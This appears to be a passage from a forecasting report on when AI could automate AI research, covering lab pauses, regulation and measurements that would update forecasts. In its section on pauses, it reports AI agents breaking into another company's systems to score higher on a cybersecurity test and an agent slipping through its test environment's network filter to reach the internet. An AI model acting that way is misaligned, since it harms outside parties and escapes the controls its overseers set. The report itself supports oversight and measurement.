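While people do most of the research, Chinese labs can stay close by copying the leaders, which saves them from repeating the leaders' failed experiments. Copying would help less once AI does most of the research, because a Chinese lab could have the same algorithms as an American one and still do far less research if it had fewer chips to run its AI researchers. A Chinese lab is unlikely to be first in 2027 unless it finds a method that needs much less compute or the American labs slow down. Over a longer period, export controls might matter less if China learned to make enough advanced chips of its own.

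### New companies founded for self-improvement

Unlike Meta, new companies have plenty of ideas about self-improvement but very little compute. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 but had no dedicated contract for compute by mid-October, according to FutureSearch. At about $2 an hour each, the whole sum would rent roughly 59,000 H100-equivalents for one year, or a twentieth of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The hundreds of millions raised by Recursive Superintelligence would rent even fewer. Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's new company, has signed up for one of Google Cloud's largest clusters of new Nvidia chips, so it depends on a much bigger competitor.

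Sakana AI thinks it can turn this shortage into an advantage. The Tokyo company, which helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, has set up an RSI Lab to look for self-improvement methods that need few trials. Its ShinkaEvolve system, which evolves computer programs, solved a difficult optimization problem in only 150 attempts and found a better way to spread work among the parts of a large model. Another Sakana agent beat all 804 human entrants in a programming contest. The company hopes such methods will let countries with modest computing resources build self-improving AI.

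These are good results on problems where a program can score each attempt with little compute. Testing whether an idea improves a frontier model still takes a lot of compute, and Sakana AI itself reports self-modifications that pass benchmarks and then fail in use. An efficient method would also be just as useful to the big labs. If it let a small company do ten times as much research with the same chips, Google or OpenAI could adopt it and get the same tenfold gain on a hundred times as many chips. Sakana AI plans to publish its work openly, which would make its methods easier to adopt. A start-up could still reach recursive self-improvement first if its method was hard to copy and worked so well that compute hardly mattered, but none of these companies has shown anything close to that so far.

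## How pauses and rules would change the dates and the order

Chips and money matter less if a lab decides to stop or a government makes it stop. The most aggressive forecasts leave this possibility out. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows the work by much, and Christiano attached a similar condition to his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. A forecast of what will actually happen must also account for the likelihood of a slowdown.

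### What a pause does to a forecast

Suppose the chance of SAR in 2027 is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a pause long enough to rule it out. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.

This assumes that a pause is equally likely whether or not SAR is close. But companies and governments are more likely to act if AI is advancing quickly or has just caused an accident. If the chance of a pause is 30% in futures where SAR would otherwise arrive in 2027 and 10% in the rest, the overall chance of a pause is still 20%, but the chance of SAR in 2027 falls to 35%.

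A short pause matters much less. If the 50% probability is spread evenly over 2027, a six-week delay moves about six percentage points into 2028. The delay moves more if most of the probability falls late in the year.

### What the pauses so far have cost

OpenAI has paused twice. In July its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many experiments with its Astra models were waiting to move to more secure systems.

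OpenAI's second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. An agent had found a gap in its test environment's network filter and reached a public chatbot on the internet. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says this pause was wider than the one in August and covered training, evaluation and any use of the newest models with tools. OpenAI also abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one.

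Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no figure for lost research time. The estimates below are rough, and depend on how much of a lab's research needed the work that stopped:

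| Slowdown | What stopped | Length | Research time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | 14 days | 5 to 7 days, if a third to a half of research depended on it |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | 6 to 11 days, if half to all of research depended on it, plus the abandoned run |
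| Anthropic, November to January | First stage of training for the next model | At least 6 weeks | Up to 6 weeks for that model if the delay does not grow, less for research as a whole |

OpenAI's two pauses therefore set it back perhaps two weeks, not counting the abandoned run. Its new safeguards may set it back by about as much every year. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's activity uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. If the monitored activity takes half of the company's research compute, the same research now needs 10% more chips. If labour and compute are equally important, research slows by about 5%, or two and a half weeks a year.

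OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The first review matters more for recursive self-improvement (RSI), because RSI depends on the models that researchers use. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but that decision alone did not stop its researchers from using the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a stricter check, which would require a lab to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

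### What the labs say they would do

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that frontier developers prepare a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down or pause. It did not offer to stop alone, reasoning that less cautious developers could use a one-sided moratorium to catch up, according to heise online's *Skynet scenario*. A month later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, Fortune (2026) reported. Signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

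Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs must improve their models more slowly and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab with employee-level access, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators can check that a lab is keeping its promises, but their presence alone does not slow it down.

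If Anthropic meets its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", its policy requires it to take further safety measures and account publicly for the risks, but does not automatically require it to stop training either. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, which leaves the decision to the company.

The most specific proposal is a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, suggests a law that would bar a significantly more capable model from helping to improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

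Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, points out that a 14-day wait before using each new model would gain the world only 84 days, even over six generations. That estimate is too high because he assumes that no progress happens during the wait, but researchers can still use the previous model. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, each wait delays progress by about five days at the new pace, so six generations would gain only about four weeks.

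A longer wait would limit how often one model can help build the next. With a 90-day wait, at most four generations a year could build on one another, however fast the research became. With a 14-day wait, the limit would be 26, which is far too high to slow any lab at present. A lab might avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counts as a significantly more capable model.

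### What governments could do in 2027

Most existing rules apply when a company offers a model to the public, but recursive self-improvement could begin with a model used only inside the lab. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* interprets the EU's AI Act and California's law as covering externally deployed models, and internal models only in some cases.

The EU has the strongest powers already in force. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, less than the company spends on compute in three weeks. Losing the European market would hurt more, but a lab that expected RSI within months might accept the loss. Some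 lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers internal testing.

Federal review of new models in the United States is still voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei's waiting period would apply directly to internal models, because it restricts what a lab may do with a model before selling it. Such a law looks unlikely to take effect early in 2027. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Lotz notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. But Congress would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

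The government can act quickly without a new law. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order did not target research, but it shows that Washington could intervene within days of a serious accident.

Talks between the United States and China have so far produced a hotline for incidents and an agreement to share information about AI dangers, neither of which limits training. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a cap on new data-centre capacity in both countries, arguing that RSI depends on adding a lot of it. Such a cap would be relatively easy to check because new gigawatt-scale sites are hard to hide. It would do little to stop RSI from starting on chips the labs already have,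 though it could limit how far RSI went.

A pause long enough to delay SAR past 2027 therefore has perhaps a 10–20% chance, mostly because a worse accident could change minds quickly. That would reduce a 50% forecast for SAR in 2027 to 40–45%, or slightly less if pauses are more likely when SAR is near. Short pauses are much more likely, and OpenAI expects to need more of them.

### One lab or all of them

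Suppose the leading lab would reach SAR in September 2027 and its closest rival in December. If only the leader pauses for six months, the rival gets there first, and SAR arrives only three months later than it would have. If both pause for six months, SAR arrives in March 2028 and the leader still gets there first. If only the rival pauses, the date does not change.

The leader's pause might delay RSI by a little more than three months, because the rival would have fewer new ideas to copy. But if Amodei is right that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, no lab can delay RSI by much on its own, and Anthropic could lose the lead, if it has one, because of its six-week delay.

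A joint pause could also delay progress by less than its own length. If labs stop only their large training runs, chips continue to arrive and researchers continue to test ideas on small models. Suppose growth in chips normally accounts for half of progress and continues at its usual rate, while better algorithms account for the other half and advance at half speed. After a six-month pause, the labs would have the chips and algorithms for four and a half months of normal progress. Once they had trained new models, they would be only about six weeks behind where they would have been without the pause. A pause that also covered AI-run research and small experiments would cause a longer delay but be harder to verify.

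A joint pause wouldn't preserve the order perfectly either. Google could add more chips while it waited, and a lab with many untested ideas would benefit from the extra time for small experiments. But a joint pause would protect the current leader far better than if it stopped alone. This partly supports the complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the call for a slowdown comes from the company currently winning the race. Anthropic's decision to delay its own model is some evidence that it also has other motives.

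### Would rivals simply overtake?

The usual objection to a pause is that the most careful labs would stop and the least careful would take the lead. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that a lab can afford expensive safety measures only while it is ahead, so if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

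Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also opposes asking labs to stop unilaterally. According to Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded labs. If both fail, he wants to keep open a "plan C" in which those labs race ahead and use their lead to work on safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that plan C is no different from any other plan in which people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate. He is right about the effect on dates, since plan C would bring RSI forward.

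The objection is strong against an open-ended pause by one lab but much weaker against a conditional one. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a lab stop its frontier training, move staff to safety research and products, and resume if no other lab follows. A lab with a three-month lead could try this for two months and still be ahead if its rivals continued at the same pace. It would be hard to tell whether the others had really followed, and Irving doubts that companies are good at acting on such ambiguous evidence.

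A joint pause is more practical for frontier AI than for most software because only a few companies can train frontier models, and they need enormous data centres that outsiders can find. It is much harder to see what those data centres are being used for. Evaluators can check whether a large training run has stopped, but thousands of AI agents running small research experiments could look much like thousands of agents working for customers, so someone would have to inspect the lab's records as well as its buildings. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry, so American labs could probably verify a pause of a few months if they wanted one. They may also need government support, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.

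Chinese labs are only about four months behind, which limits how long such a pause could last. An American pause longer than four months might let them catch up, though they would probably need more time than that because they have fewer chips and would have less American work to copy. American labs could delay RSI by several months without China joining them, but the delay of a year or two that Amodei wants would almost certainly need Beijing's agreement and some way to check what Chinese data centres were doing.

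## Observations that would raise or lower the estimates

By mid-2027 Anthropic will probably have trained two or three more models, and its rivals will have trained theirs. The results could raise or lower the forecasts substantially. The size of each change should depend on how much more likely the result is if a self-improvement loop is starting than if it is not.

### How far one result should move a forecast

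Anyone who would raise their forecast after a further speed-up in the next models has to lower it if none appears. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the loop is starting, and a speed-up has a 60% chance of appearing if it is and a 20% chance if it is not. The speed-up is three times as likely with the loop as without it, so seeing one raises the odds from even to 3 to 1, or 75%. The chance of seeing no speed-up is 40% with the loop and 80% without it, so if none appears, the odds fall to 1 to 2, or 33%.

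A second, independent result of the same strength would raise the odds to 9:1, or 90%. Another analyst's curve fitted to the same scores would raise them much less. Once one analysis has found a faster pace, the next will probably find it too, say 95% of the time if the loop is starting and 85% if it is not. The odds would then rise from 3:1 to about 3.4:1, and the forecast from 75% to 77%. Much of the news in November 2026 was of this kind, because several forecasters were reacting to the same METR assessment.

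People who start from different odds can accept the same evidence and still disagree. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Evidence that is three times as likely if this will happen as if it won't would raise Erdil's estimate to 43%. The same evidence would raise a 50% estimate to 75%, so the gap would still be about 30 percentage points.

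Erdil's and Kokotajlo's predictions for 2027 offer few good tests of whose timeline is right. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which could presumably do the same. If AI manages both tasks, that would be little reason to favour either forecast over the other.

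### Observations that bear on the date

It helps to set the tests before the results arrive. METR's 2025 survey with the Forecasting Research Institute carefully defined a threefold acceleration, but METR still saw signs that participants had understood it differently. The cut-offs below are rough judgements, and results between them should move a forecast only a little.

| Observation by mid-2027 | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it | Who can see it |
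|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of Anthropic's capability index over its next two or three internal models | 3 times the pace before October 2025 | Below 1.5 times | Anthropic, and METR if invited back |
| AI's effect on the pace, in a repeat of METR's assessment | 2.5 times or more | 1.3 times or less | The same |
| Extra research from a model three index points better, in a randomised trial | Over 50% | 30% or less | Nobody, without a trial |
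| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | Over 50% | Below 35% | The public, by Anthropic's own count |
| How often Claude's proposed next step beats a good human decision | 40% or more | Still about 20% | The public, when Anthropic publishes it |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency while experiment compute triples | Ninefold or more | About threefold | The labs |
| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | Over half | Below a fifth | The labs |

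Anthropic detects acceleration by fitting two straight lines to its index, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. This can show one change of pace but not a continuing rise, so scores from the next models are needed to tell whether the pace is still increasing. Suppose the index used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19. Over four months it would gain about 6 points at the present pace, or 10 if the pace had risen to 30 points a year, three times the old one. Over six months it would gain 9.5 or 15. If the measured gain could be off by three points, four months of data would barely distinguish the two paces, and six months would do so more clearly.

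A steady slope would be good evidence against a fast loop but weak evidence against a slow one. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a lab with a reproduction number of 1.1 and a six-month development cycle could amplify a small gain by at most 21% in a year. No index is precise enough to detect an effect that small. The paper recommends estimating the feedback directly over successive cycles.

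A repeat of METR's assessment could be compared with the AI Futures Project's figures, which have AI's effect on the pace rising from 1.2 times in May 2026 to 1.7 in November. If the gain above 1 kept doubling every 3.3 months, the effect would reach about 3.5 times by May 2027. If the gain took twice as long to double, the effect would reach 2.3. Another reading of 1.7 would suggest a lasting speed-up that does not compound. A reading of 1.3 would be back at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026, which was 1.15 to 1.3 according to Mowshowitz. METR would probably use Anthropic's index again, so the assessment and the slope should not count as two separate results.

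Labour uplift is the hardest of these to measure without self-reports, because so many people now refuse to work without AI. A trial could avoid that problem by giving everyone AI and randomly assigning only which model they get, and a lab could run it within weeks. Cunningham and colleagues call for a trial to measure what extra capability is worth. Their threshold is 15% more research effort per index point, so a model three points better would have to raise research effort by 52%. They estimate 9% per point for recent models, which would mean a 30% increase. The threshold is demanding because it covers all research effort, including compute. If labour and compute matter equally, staff with the better model would have to get 2.3 times as much done as colleagues using the older one.

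Counting merged code also avoids self-reports, but the count has become hard to interpret. A commenter on Kwa's estimate pointed out that if other work takes half of a researcher's time, and useful code can grow only as fast as that work does, useful code can at most double. Anthropic's merged code rose eightfold, so either the other work is not a strict limit or much of the new code adds little. The share of technical advances that AI produced would be more informative, and Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to publish it.

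Whether AI starts to choose research directions matters more. Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, but Claude can "lead" a task that a person chose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking staff how much AI contributed each time they set a research agenda or approve a major training run. It also cites a 2025 study in which AI predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. If Claude's suggestions were as good as good human decisions, judges comparing the two would prefer Claude's about half the time.

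In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defines full automation as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%. No company will try this, but one could give similar projects to AI alone and to a team of people with AI. If automation were full by Cotra's definition, the mixed team should be less than a third faster. If it were three times as fast, people would still be essential.

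Progress per unit of experiment compute is a partial check on the capability index. If Anthropic's overall pace has doubled, Cotra's method implies that its algorithms are improving at least ninefold a year instead of threefold. A lab could measure how much less compute it now needs to reach last year's scores. A threefold gain would suggest that the index overstates the acceleration.

The last row of the table follows from figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. In those data, each index point makes AI labour worth roughly 16–35% more, and a lab benefits in proportion to the share of its research budget spent on running AI. For the benefit to reach 15% per point, that share has to be about half, even using the 35% figure. Because the data are out of date and the formula assumes that labs divide their budgets efficiently, a share of 40% would not rule out a self-sustaining loop,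 but a share of 5% would make one hard to believe.

The table omits METR's time horizon because it no longer distinguishes well between strong models. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent with anything from no progress since Opus 4.5 to a twelvefold gain in under three months.

### Experiments on the compute bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu modelled experiments in two ways using the same company data, and got opposite answers about whether scarce compute would stop recursive self-improvement. More data of that kind may therefore not settle the question. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes deliberately varying the conditions of research.

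One experiment would randomly give researchers different compute budgets and measure how much each improves an algorithm. If labour and compute matter equally, the competing theories predict these results, relative to a researcher with a full budget:

| Compute budget | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | ρ = −0.4 | Strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 71% | 69% | 50% |
| One tenth | 32% | 24% | 10% |
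| One hundredth | 10% | 4% | 1% |

Small cuts would be nearly useless for telling the first two theories apart. If researchers typically differ by a factor of two, it would take around 60 people per group to distinguish 32% from 24%, but only about five per group to distinguish 10% from 4%.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest randomising labour, using AI agents instead of people to save money. Agents would also make it practical to multiply labour a hundredfold. Their cheapest option is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling researchers raises output by 41% under Cobb-Douglas and by 38% with ρ at −0.4, a difference too small for any manager to judge. The survey could still detect a strict bottleneck, where extra researchers would add nothing.

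A second experiment would take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in steadily larger ones. If a method that saves 30% of compute in a small model still saves 30% in one ten thousand times larger, researchers can make progress with small experiments, and compute is less of a bottleneck. If the saving disappears, they need trials close to frontier size. Only a few companies could afford the largest runs in this experiment.

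The third experiment would separate the effects of better algorithms and better data, for example by training old and new model designs on both old and new datasets. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most software progress might come from data quality, and much of the rest from a handful of changes that help mainly at large scale. Ho and Whitfill would think a software intelligence explosion less likely if data turned out to be the main source of progress. That inference seems weaker now that AI can produce and filter much of the data.

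Studying what stops AI from doing the research tasks, such as its need for many examples, as one reader suggested doing instead, would help predict when research will be automated, but not how much progress would follow. The compute experiments mostly concern the later stages. Davidson calculated for Forethought that software progress could speed up about 30-fold even with ρ at −0.2, so only a result near the strict bottleneck should greatly lower the chance of a loop in 2027.

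### Observations that bear on the order of the labs

An assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, with the same access METR had at Anthropic, would do the most to show which lab is likely to reach recursive self-improvement first. METR has already worked with both on pilot risk assessments. OpenAI is level with Anthropic on the public index, so it would become the favourite if its pace were found to have risen 2.5-fold, while a rise of 1.5-fold or less would strengthen the case for Anthropic. Each lab would need to be assessed on the same tasks, because Anthropic's index relies mostly on its own benchmarks.

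METR spent ten days checking Claude Mythos 5.1, and a smaller step would be to repeat that check on each lab's best internal model. METR's own tests included an open-ended research task and a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Repeating the check would compare the models directly, but it wouldn't measure how much research each lab gets out of them.

A lab could be further ahead than its released models show. Suppose two labs' public models are equally capable, but one lab's staff use a model six months ahead of its public one and the other's staff use a model two months ahead. The first lab is about four months ahead. A lab that starts holding models back for longer while its public models keep pace has probably moved ahead, unless security reviews explain the delay.

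Labs could also compare the share of compute they give to AI-run research. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That implies a starting share below 1%, but the share today could be 5% or 50%. If OpenAI were at 40% and Anthropic at 10%, Anthropic's claim to lead in automation would look much weaker.

Senior researchers' moves are easier to follow but harder to interpret. If several leaders of model training left Anthropic for the same rival within a few months, that would lower Anthropic's estimated chance of being first, and a return of researchers to Google DeepMind would raise Google's. A single departure is weak evidence, because people also leave over pay, safety or a wish to start a company.

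### What is hidden, and proposals to disclose it

Outsiders can see public benchmark scores, the moves of well-known researchers and whatever figures the companies choose to release. METR published a table showing which evidence Anthropic's redactions let it discuss. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February risk report also relied on internal research tests, monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey that the company did not publish in full. Labs presumably know what they spend on running AI for research, but they may never have collected results that require a randomised trial.

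Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and assess how practical and how sensitive each one is. Labs can fairly easily report their research headcount, how they divide their compute, and what share of their spending goes to compute. Tracking how researchers spend their time requires new software and raises privacy problems. No single measure is enough, because a rising share of spending on compute could mean that AI is replacing researchers or only that the lab has bought a lot of chips. If headcount also fell while progress sped up, replacement would be the more likely explanation.

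Chan and colleagues recommend reporting the more sensitive figures to governments confidentially, which could be done as industry-wide totals. Totals would help show when a self-improvement loop began, but not which lab was ahead. Disclosure also doesn't settle what to do if a figure is high. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported measures of productivity, automation and oversight without proposing a level at which they would trigger limits.

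Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside verification is premature while companies make few standardised claims to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Estimates of acceleration have a similar problem, since METR's result depended heavily on its choice of method. Having a second team analyse the same data could therefore be more useful than getting a second verdict from a team without access to it.

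The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposes the most transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as letting anyone see nearly everything an AI researcher sees, including training code, and run the same experiments. This would answer most of the questions about dates and show how the labs rank, but it would also change that ranking by giving every lab the leader's methods.

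Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence. Congress could then examine the redacted material without giving it to competitors, as long as it kept the material confidential. But Congress would still have no equivalent assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare with Anthropic's.
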